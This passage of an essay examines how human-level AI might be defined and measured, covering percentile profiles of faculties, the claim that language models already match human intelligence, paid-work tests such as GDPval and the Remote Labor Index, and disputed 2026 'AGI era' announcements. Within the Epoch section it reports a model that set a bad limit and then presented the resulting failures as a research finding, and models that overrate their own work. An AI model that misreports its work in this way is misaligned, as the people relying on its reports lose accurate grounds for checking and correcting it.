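No official scores have appeared for models later than GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which came out in November, still used their 2025 figures. Anyone can grade a newer model by hand, since the definition is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Some of the old scores are surely out of date. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback on right and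 wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra did something very similar when it learned the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by playing them.

### A percentile for each faculty

Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people. Their proposal, published in March 2026, includes human scores in the measurement. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowing about one's own thinking, such as noticing that one is guessing. Executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several building blocks at once.

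The protocol has three stages. First, evaluators test the system on many tasks aimed at each faculty. The tasks should be private, so the system can't have been trained on them, and an outside party should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format and in how hard people find them, because some tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines.

Next, the evaluators give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. This is a lower bar than a well-educated adult, but because it describes a real population, the evaluators can measure its performance instead of assuming it.

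Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system at the 80th percentile for reasoning and the 15th for learning gets a profile showing both numbers, with no overall score. The evaluators should also report how uncertain each number is, partly because a model can give very different answers when given the same task again.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people would be above the median on all ten. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. But people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. If a common factor accounts for half the variation in each score, which is about what psychologists find, and the scores follow bell curves, one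 person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. A person whose profile looks average on every faculty would therefore be unusually well-rounded, and almost nobody would reach the 99th percentile on all ten.

Some AI abilities also have no human counterpart, which complicates the proposal. People read with their eyes or fingers, while a language model receives text directly. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. Some systems perceive their surroundings by lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Humans don't have lidar, so there is no human percentile for it. Such abilities can make a system more useful without making it more human-equivalent.

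Tools cause a similar difficulty. If a system searches the internet during a history test meant to measure memory, the test measures its ability to search instead. Burnell and colleagues, who want to test whole systems, would give the human participants the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious, and call search and very long inputs "capability contortions" that hide poor memory. The distinction may not matter to an employer who just needs the correct date, but it matters for predicting which tasks the system will fail at, because a search engine can't find a conversation that nobody wrote down.

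| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference human | A well-educated adult with mastery of every tested area | A representative sample of adults with upper secondary education |
| Tasks | Public descriptions and examples, which anyone can grade | Private tests, which an outside party checks |
| Result | Ten scores and a total | Ten percentiles and no total |
| Speed | A tenth of the total | A separate measurement |
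| Attention and metacognition | No separate scores | A faculty each |
| Systems scored | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Three invented examples |

Neither framework covers the whole person. Hendrycks and colleagues omit physical skill, and their examples are specific to English. They spread social skills across several abilities, so reading a face counts as vision and working out what somebody believes counts as reasoning. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot but give no details for touch or smell. They also set aside a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do as opposed to what it can do, such as whether a program that can check a contract carefully usually does so.

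The larger gap in the DeepMind proposal is that most of the measuring remains to be done. The proposal says that good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that nobody has yet established how well each faculty predicts performance in practical work. The older framework has produced some numbers, but the percentile profile is a better definition of human equivalence because it compares a system with people who actually took the tests.

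### Are jagged capabilities a fact about AI?

GPT-5's profile is clearly jagged, since it is far above most people at mathematics and far below almost everyone at storing new memories.

Raw benchmark scores are much weaker evidence of jaggedness, because they depend on how hard the tests are. A person who gets 98 per cent on a spelling test and 41 per cent on a physics exam may be equally good at both subjects. Huxiu, a Chinese technology news site, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which imitates office procedures. Someone would have to give both benchmarks to people before the two scores could be used to compare Astra's strengths and weaknesses with a human's.

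A scale of human percentiles puts the median person at 50 on every ability, so that person's profile is flat by construction. Anything with a different history will look jagged beside it, such as an octopus, which can control eight arms independently but can't read.

If GPT-5 were the standard instead, its profile would be the flat one, and people would look very uneven because they remember last week's film well but take all day to read a book. Most models would look fairly even if the standard were the typical language model, at least on the benchmarks that Krakauer analysed, where scores mostly rise together.

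So how jagged a system's profile looks depends partly on which humans it is compared with, but the choice of humans doesn't change what the system can do. GPT-5, for example, could solve calculus problems but couldn't remember yesterday's conversation.

The human scale also makes sense for judging whether a machine can take part in human society, because people have arranged jobs, schools and contracts around abilities that usually come together in a person. A manager who asks someone to write up a meeting assumes that person will remember it the next day. A machine that breaks this assumption causes trouble, even if its combination of abilities is natural for a machine.

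### The argument that AI is already there

In February 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in the journal *Nature* that no further progress was necessary. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks wrote the piece with Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist. Laid out in steps, their reasoning is this:

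1. A general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, with real competence across many domains.
2. Individual humans have general intelligence, so it can't require things that no individual has, such as perfect reliability or mastery of every field.
3. It doesn't require a body, independent goals or quick learning either, even though people have them.
4. People judge each other's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines in the same way.
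5. The best language models converse like people and solve problems at expert level in several domains.
6. Those models therefore have general intelligence at the human level.

Johnson, describing the argument for the university, says the evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest is the Turing-test level, which covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle, expert tier includes gold medals in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in multiple domains, and competent practical reasoning. The highest, superhuman tier consists of revolutionary discoveries. Chen and his co-authors hold that models have reached the two lower tiers, and that requiring the highest would disqualify nearly everyone alive.

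Evidence for the conversational tier could include GPT-4.5's 73 per cent success rate in a Turing test, which was higher than that of the human participants. In Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's design, each judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side and then had to pick the human, so every win for GPT-4.5 was a loss for a real person. The researchers had instructed the model to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that persona, it won only 36 per cent of the time. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, won 23 per cent.

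The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without improving its reasoning, so the Turing test mostly measured how human the model seemed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that current models can pass the Turing test and many other behavioural tests, but adds that small changes to a task can still make them fail and that what they do as agents sometimes contradicts what they write. The expert-level results are better evidence for the argument than the Turing test results.

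### The replies

Most of the published replies accept the test results but dispute what follows from them. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus first object to the definition, arguing that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations and that recent writers have weakened it to broad success on benchmarks. The original meaning they describe fits Goertzel and Pennachin's use of the term better than Gubrud's, so AGI had no single original meaning for recent writers to weaken.

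They also question the inference from behaviour to intelligence. Pigeons can learn to tell photographs with people in them from those without, even when the photographs are new to them, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons have human concepts. In one study, people and language models often agreed on how reliable news sources were. When the evidence was thin or mixed, however, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models kept giving confident answers.

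The study is a good warning against trusting matching verdicts. But the researchers found the difference by observing behaviour, specifically how confident each side was, so the study supports testing a wider range of behaviour more than giving up on behavioural tests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discounted the mathematical results AI had produced by early 2026 because they recombined existing techniques and some answered obscure questions. That argument is weaker now, since GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture.

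In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects to judging people and machines by the same rule. Nobody fully understands how the brain produces intelligent behaviour, so there is no rival explanation for that behaviour in people. There is one for language models, Vannacci argues, because engineers built them to predict text and know the principle on which they work. On this view, establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour that this mechanism can't explain.

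This requirement is too strict. If neuroscientists completely explained human behaviour in terms of brain cells, people would still be intelligent. "It predicts text" also describes the training goal, and gives little information about the calculations a trained network uses to meet it. Johnson quotes Leon Bergen as saying that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

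The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better argument against the behavioural rule in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that looked up its answers in the table would behave just like a person but have no intelligence. The table would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin is arguing only that good output doesn't guarantee intelligence.

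Maudlin adds that judging people by their behaviour depends on background knowledge. Shoppers can identify fruit at a glance because grocers don't usually stock imitations. Shoppers who knew that a factory was making convincing fakes would be right to look more closely. Likewise, a person's good answer is strong evidence of intelligence partly because the listener knows it came from a human brain rather than a hidden phone. This defeats the claim that identical behaviour must always be equally strong evidence of intelligence. It doesn't rule out intelligence in language models, which are not look-up tables and often deal with questions that nobody has written down before.

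The objection also matters less for human equivalence than for intelligence, because a look-up table that handled every task as well as a person would still be human-equivalent. But the fruit example supports Mitchell's point about bar exams and is a reason to give a machine a wider range of tests than a person would need.

Other commenters at Daily Nous dispute the list of things that intelligence doesn't require. Chen and his co-authors compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, and note that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't diminish his intelligence. Will Conner replies that general intelligence may well require forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. He also points out that Hawking had a body and a will of his own, which makes him a poor comparison for a disembodied program.

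Daniel Story finds an inconsistency in the argument. Its proponents define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, but accuse critics who mention tasks involving movement of bias toward humans. Declaring that motor control isn't cognitive would remove the inconsistency, but that is a choice about which tasks to include, and Burnell and colleagues chose to include motor control.

Chen's group argue that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is just as good as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi objects that the gap between an infant and a language model is far larger, because a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the language a model is trained on. Her objection is irrelevant if general intelligence means having skills, but close to decisive if, as Chollet holds, intelligence is the efficiency of acquiring them.

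Some readers commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) think that comparing a model with one human sets the bar too low. Chen and his co-authors don't require a model to beat physicists at physics and number theorists at number theory, because no individual does both. One commenter answers that no individual has a model's memory, data or electricity supply either, and proposes comparing the model with a human who uses the same amount of energy and space. The commenter likens doing otherwise to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that "we achieved flight". This is a reasonable complaint about efficiency, but a model that matched human abilities would still have human-level intelligence, however much energy it used.

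Another reader doubts that there is a single system to assess, since the companies that sell the models draw the boundaries between one model and the next, and between two conversations with the same model. For testing, at least, researchers can deal with this by specifying the version, harness and session before the test begins.

The blog post *Turing cycles* rejects the question of whether AI has reached human-level intelligence. It describes such intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so that the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. The two frameworks support this view. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 57 per cent in October 2025, and four months later Chen and colleagues declared human-level intelligence achieved. Their conclusions differed because Hendrycks and colleagues required every listed ability, while Chen and colleagues were willing to treat any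 particular one as inessential, and not because of a breakthrough in between.

Chen's group is right that perfection and universal mastery are unfair requirements, but its claim that language models can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do is weaker. Conversation and olympiad problems are a small part of what people do with their minds, and in 2025 the leading models could not retain new memories from one day to the next. David Duffy, commenting at Daily Nous, compares models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that destroys recent memory, and argues that such deficits don't remove general intelligence. That may well be true, but people with severe Korsakoff's syndrome often can't live alone or hold a job.

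## Equivalence measured by paid work

One proposed standard for human-level AI is the "employment test", which machines pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The test measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nils Nilsson, a robotics pioneer at Stanford University, suggested it as a replacement for the Turing test in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*

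A human-like manner helps little on this test, since a payroll clerk who pays the wrong people will soon lose the job, however pleasant they are to talk to. The test also covers any ability a job requires, including those psychologists haven't listed. But many narrow machines, each built for one job, could together pass it without any of them being general. Nilsson therefore argued for building general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any job, much as they train a new employee.

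The best-known version of the economic standard is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI, as METR quotes it, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nilsson's test required only acceptable work, so a machine exactly as good as a person at every job would pass it but would not meet OpenAI's definition. However, the charter's definition covers only "most" work, so a system could meet it and still be very bad at a large minority of jobs.

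### What the charter's words leave open

"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs someone to check every step. A lawyer with an AI assistant may draft contracts faster and better than a lawyer without one, but that shows what the two can do together. To meet the charter's definition, the system would have to produce contracts the client could use without the lawyer correcting them.

Because "systems" is plural, the definition has the same problem with narrow machines as Nilsson's. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800, and machines now outperform people at ploughing, threshing and much of the rest of that work. A collection of farm machinery would therefore go a long way toward meeting the definition for the economy of 1800, although none of the machines is generally intelligent. If the definition refers to current paid work instead, the standard may keep moving further away, because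 people stop earning wages for work that machines do cheaply. The definition needs a date, such as the work people were doing in 2018, and a requirement that the same system can do many different jobs.

For paid work, the obvious human to compare a system with is whoever would otherwise get the job, such as a professional translator. Outperforming that person could mean doing the work better, faster or at a lower cost. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argues that customers should care about the price per completed task, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). By that measure, a system could outperform a person by doing slightly worse work for a hundredth of the price.

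Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the Australian magazine Information Age that "economically valuable" is a value judgement. What counts depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and the phrase favours productivity over things such as care and ethical judgement. Unpaid work is the clearest case. A parent looking after a child at home earns nothing, but if two neighbours paid each other to look after each other's children, the same work would become economically valuable, though machines would be no more or less capable than before.

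Some definitions exclude physical work. METR reserves the term AGI for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last months. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. Mollick points out that this excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve. For example, the definition would cover a nurse's notes but not the rest of the shift. Both standards are reasonable, but a system that met either would still fall short of Nilsson's.

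The word "most" causes the biggest differences. Suppose an economy has 100 workers in three sectors, and an AI system outperforms them at some kinds of task:

| Sector | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Kinds of task | Kinds the system does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | 30 | $100,000 | $3.00 million | 60 | 54 |
| Care | 45 | $30,000 | $1.35 million | 25 | 5 |
| Building | 25 | $40,000 | $1.00 million | 15 | 0 |
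| Total | 100 | | $5.35 million | 100 | 59 |

Everyone works the same hours, and within a sector each kind of task takes an equal share of the time and pay. The system therefore does 90 per cent of office work and 20 per cent of care work better than people. Weighted by wages, its share of the economy is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 3.00 + 0.2 \times 1.35 + 0 \times 1.00}{5.35} \approx 56\%$$

Suppose also that only ten office workers have jobs made up entirely of tasks the system does better, and that families do as much unpaid care as 50 full-time carers would. Valued at carers' wages, that care adds $1.5 million of work, and the system could do a fifth of it.

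| What "most" counts | System's share | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, in offices only | 90% | Yes |
| Kinds of task | 59% | Yes |
| Pay | 56% | Yes |
| Pay, including unpaid care | 48% | No |
| Hours of work | 36% | No |
| Complete jobs | 10% | No |

The system is the same in every row, but its seller and a union of care workers could use different measures to truthfully disagree about whether it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Counting complete jobs is closest to Nilsson's test and is by far the strictest measure, since a single task that the system can't do keeps a person in the job. Measuring by wages is the most natural reading of "economically valuable", but the system passes that measure mainly because office workers earn more.

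### AGI as a contract term

For several years, whether AGI had arrived was also a legal question, because OpenAI licensed its technology to Microsoft, its largest investor, on terms that excluded AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain at Microsoft's expense by declaring AGI early. The charter's wording would have been a poor way to settle a disagreement between them.

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had defined AGI by a financial threshold of $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check a profit figure, which is useful in a contract, but profit is poor evidence of ability. The iPhone has been very profitable without being able to do most human work, and a company could make no profit from a system that could do every job if it gave the system away. METR lists the profit threshold among definitions based on economic effects, along with one from Satya Nadella,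 Microsoft's chief executive, of 10 per cent economic growth. Growth is also poor evidence of ability, because it depends partly on how quickly people adopt the technology.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This took the decision away from OpenAI, which had the most to gain, though the panel would still have needed a definition of AGI. OpenAI was to keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. A further revision in 2026 made those payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress, so reaching AGI would no longer end them.

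### GDPval: judging the finished document

OpenAI released GDPval in 2025 to measure how well AI does economically valuable work. The company chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American gross domestic product (GDP), and within them 44 occupations done largely on a computer, such as accounting, law and nursing management. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes any files needed and requires a finished product, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a care plan.

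Other professionals from the same occupation compare the system's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. Two equally good experts would each win about half the contests that weren't ties, so a system that wins 50 per cent of them has matched the experts.

The graders often disagree with one another. According to Justified Posteriors, a podcast on the economics of AI, they agreed on the better product only about 70 per cent of the time. This makes systems look closer to the experts than they are. Suppose one product is always truly better, and each grader recognises it with the same probability, p. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

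$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.7$$

which gives p ≈ 0.82. A system whose work was worse every single time would still win about 18 per cent of its contests. Some of the disagreement is probably a real difference in taste, however, and then there is no true winner to recognise.

A win rate also counts all losses equally. The podcast reports that 2.7 per cent of the AI's losses involved a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. A system that lost half its contests would therefore make a catastrophic error in about one of every 75 tasks. An accountant who made such errors that often would lose their job within weeks, even if the rest of their work was good.

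According to *How close is AI to taking my job*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval by February 2026 and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably done better. Epoch noted that the economic impact was still muted. Its *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) suggests that a high score might not lead to full automation because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Before an accountant's work looks like a GDPval task, someone has to find out what the client wants, collect the right files and decide to make a spreadsheet. One of the hosts of Justified Posteriors argues that much knowledge work is social coordination, often in meetings, and that producing the document doesn't automate that coordination.

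Researchers also disagree about which occupations such a benchmark should cover. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing them by their share of GDP is a mistake, because AI's effects are so unevenly distributed. Their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate in favour of fields like chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, where they expect the best models to be worth their price. That is sensible for someone deciding which model to buy, but it makes the benchmark a worse measure of human equivalence, because it selects work that machines are likely to be useful for instead of testing how much of people's work they can do.

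### The Remote Labor Index: judging the whole project

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, uses larger pieces of work. Its 240 projects come mostly from online freelance platforms, where a client had already paid someone to do them. They include product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, the average project took a professional 28.9 hours and was worth $632.60. The medians are much lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few large projects raise the averages.

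The system gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the same deliverables as the freelancer. Human evaluators compare the system's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the system's work to be at least as good. Scale Labs describes the standard as whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

When the index came out, the best agent, Manus, automated six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. Scale AI put its earnings at $1,720, or about $287 per project, compared with an average of $632.60 across all the projects, which were worth roughly $152,000 in total. As in the invented economy, the result depends on what one counts, since Manus automated 2.5 per cent of the projects but only about 1.1 per cent of their paid value.

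The failures were mostly basic. Scale AI found that 45.6 per cent of failed submissions were below professional standard and 35.7 per cent were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos, missing source files or empty folders.

By July 2026 the best system was doing six times as well. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a rate of 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives 41.3 per cent for its successor, Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

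| Model | Results published | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Some of the rise by July came from better harnesses. The Center gave the newer models a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise the work before delivery. It found the critic especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work. These aids don't invalidate the results, since a freelancer also has software and time to revise, but the models alone don't account for the sixfold improvement.

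GPT-5.2, which had matched the experts on GDPval, automated only 2.5 per cent of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks consist of realistic paid work and compare the system with professionals. GDPval tasks mainly involve producing documents, while the index's projects include working 3D models and synchronised animations, often with several files that have to fit together. How well the model did "economically valuable work" therefore depended on who had chosen the sample.

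Projects that took people longer weren't harder for the models. The models still couldn't transcribe music in July, though a skilled musician can do it quickly. But they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours.

The Center still needs human evaluators because such work is hard to judge. It built an automated judge and tuned it until its verdicts on older models matched the human ones overall. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 per cent, while human evaluators found 6.25 per cent. One project shows how this can happen. A client wanted a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this, and an AI judge that is bad at using the software may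 miss it.

Cost complicates the comparison further. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it had spent all of that every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, because the client would also have paid for the failures:

$$\frac{\$150}{0.158} \approx \$950$$

That is more than the average freelancer's price. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would come to about $363, which is less than the price of the average project but more than that of the median one. Neither figure includes the time someone must spend separating the good bathrooms from the bad ones.

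A rate of 41.3 per cent is less than "most", even for this one kind of work. But the rate more than doubled between July and November, so the best systems could soon match or outperform freelancers on most of these projects. Even then, the index would not cover meetings, clients who change their minds halfway through a project, or physical work.

### What happened at Epoch

In a test closer to hiring, Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand, using the standards they apply to each other's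 work.

In the October 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average of 65 per cent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this means the models met 65 per cent of the items on the graders' checklists, not that they could do 65 per cent of the work. Epoch can safely hand over a task only if a model meets every item, and a supervisor would have rejected or sent back the work on every task behind those scores. The models also tended to miss the difficult items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

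In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It capped the length of their output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careless human researcher might also set the limit too low, but most would get suspicious when a fifth of the answers came back blank. In another task, Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart, while Fable 5.1 made one too cluttered to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from.

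The November round included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did meet the lower standard for contractors when analysing a data centre.

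The systems' preference for their own work affects whether they count as "highly autonomous". The Center for AI Safety had to add a critic because its agents rated their own work too highly, and Epoch's models failed to identify a person's work as better than their own. A worker who makes mistakes can still work alone if they notice them, but otherwise needs a supervisor for as long as the mistakes continue.

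Epoch is one small research organisation, and its staff had to compete for their jobs, so its standard is well above that of the median office worker. The verdict of "none on any task" also understates what machines can do, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. A test that drops each task machines learn to do will show them failing all the remaining tasks, however few are left. The results are therefore better evidence about which parts of a job remain than about how much of it machines can do.

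### Has the "AGI era" begun?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he thought people might eventually date the arrival of AGI to this model, but left users to decide whether it met their own definition. A few days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

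Both men have an interest in the answer. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counts this as Huang's second such announcement of the year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here. This doesn't show that the claim is false, but it is a good reason to compare the claim with a standard that OpenAI wrote down eight years before it had Astra to sell.

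OpenAI announced the AGI era, but the evidence is against that claim by its charter's definition, which is based on economically valuable work. Astra automated about 21 per cent of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index, and in October it couldn't reliably meet Epoch's standards. GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark for economically valuable work, might have given a more favourable result, since older models had already matched experts on it, but TechRepublic noticed that OpenAI left it out of the launch materials. Defending the claim would require counting only well-defined computer tasks, as in the "offices only" row of the invented economy.

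OpenAI also defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) uses this definition in reporting Brockman's claim. It is no easier to satisfy and much harder to check. Johnson asks which humans the systems must be smarter than, at what, and with which tools.

The AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, points out that Huang gave no definition or test either. It compares what Astra had done with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Nilsson's employment test and some that Astra could not attempt without a body, such as the coffee test, in which a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. For Turing's imitation game, the Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. It also lists a proposal by the AI critic Gary Marcus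 and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who chose ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited those tasks in his response to Huang.

Some of the scores in the Society's account are directly relevant to employment. Astra got 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional work. By these measures, Astra often fails at the computer work Brockman emphasised, but without human scores for comparison, it's unclear how far it is from human level.

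The Society also objects to crediting Astra with the achievements of other systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only put it into a form that a computer could check. The charter refers to "systems", so OpenAI could reasonably count both, but this would make little difference to a standard based on paid work, because very few people earn their living by proving theorems.

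Walsh offered to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He would probably win that bet, but it tests a different standard from the charter's. Eight-year-olds do hardly any paid work, and under the charter a system can fail at anything that isn't needed for most paid work. Walsh's test is better suited to human equivalence in the sense of matching a person's full range of abilities.

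Johnson goes further, arguing that nobody can say Astra is AGI because there is no stable definition or measurement of AGI. She is right that a high benchmark score shows only how well a system performs on that benchmark. But a vague standard can still exclude clear cases. People who disagree about how many hairs a bald man can have can still agree that a man with a full head of hair isn't bald. Similarly, a system that fails on about four in five freelance projects doesn't outperform humans at most paid work of that kind, on any reading of "most".

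Brockman and Huang are right about the breadth of Astra's abilities. In OpenAI's demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also looking for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI says it can also lay out a circuit board and fill out a draft tax return. Until recently, a programmer had to write a connector for each piece of software before an AI system could use it. Brockman says Astra removes this bottleneck by working the screen as a person does. Astra is much closer to the single teachable system Nilsson hoped for than a thousand narrow machines would be.

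Brockman may also be right about the date. People usually date the telephone to 1876, when it was barely audible and almost nobody had one. If AI systems soon do most paid work, historians could choose Astra as the beginning, or Fable 5.2, which automated about twice as many of the freelance projects two months later. So far, Epoch has handed over only the making of basic charts to AI systems.

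## Reasons for aiming at human-level generality, and objections

OpenAI's mission, according to its charter, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. DeepMind has described its long-term aim as "to solve intelligence" by developing "more general and capable problem-solving systems" (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024, *Unsocial Intelligence*). OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people, and DeepMind's statement sets no human standard, so neither company asks for a machine equivalent to a person. Human-level AGI is still a milestone that companies plan around, and *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), calls it a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

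Several companies now name superintelligence as their goal instead of AGI. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Later that year, Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and Microsoft formed a superintelligence team. In September 2026, the American government renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord under that name, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). If the word covers all AI, it can't distinguish systems that far exceed the best humans, so it is becoming as vague as "AGI".

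Some of the reasons people give for aiming at human-level generality support making AI broad, others support matching human abilities in particular, and one supports only reaching that level before someone else does.

### Possible, and perhaps cheaper

People are the best evidence that general intelligence is possible. The human brain is a physical object, it can learn surgery or bookkeeping, and nobody has shown that it does anything a machine couldn't. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, describes general intelligence as a "meta-capability", an ability that helps its owner acquire other abilities. It let humans spread from the African savannah into deserts, tundra and oceanic islands. However, the existence of human intelligence doesn't show that current methods will reproduce it. Birds proved that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, but people couldn't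 have predicted from birds when that would happen.

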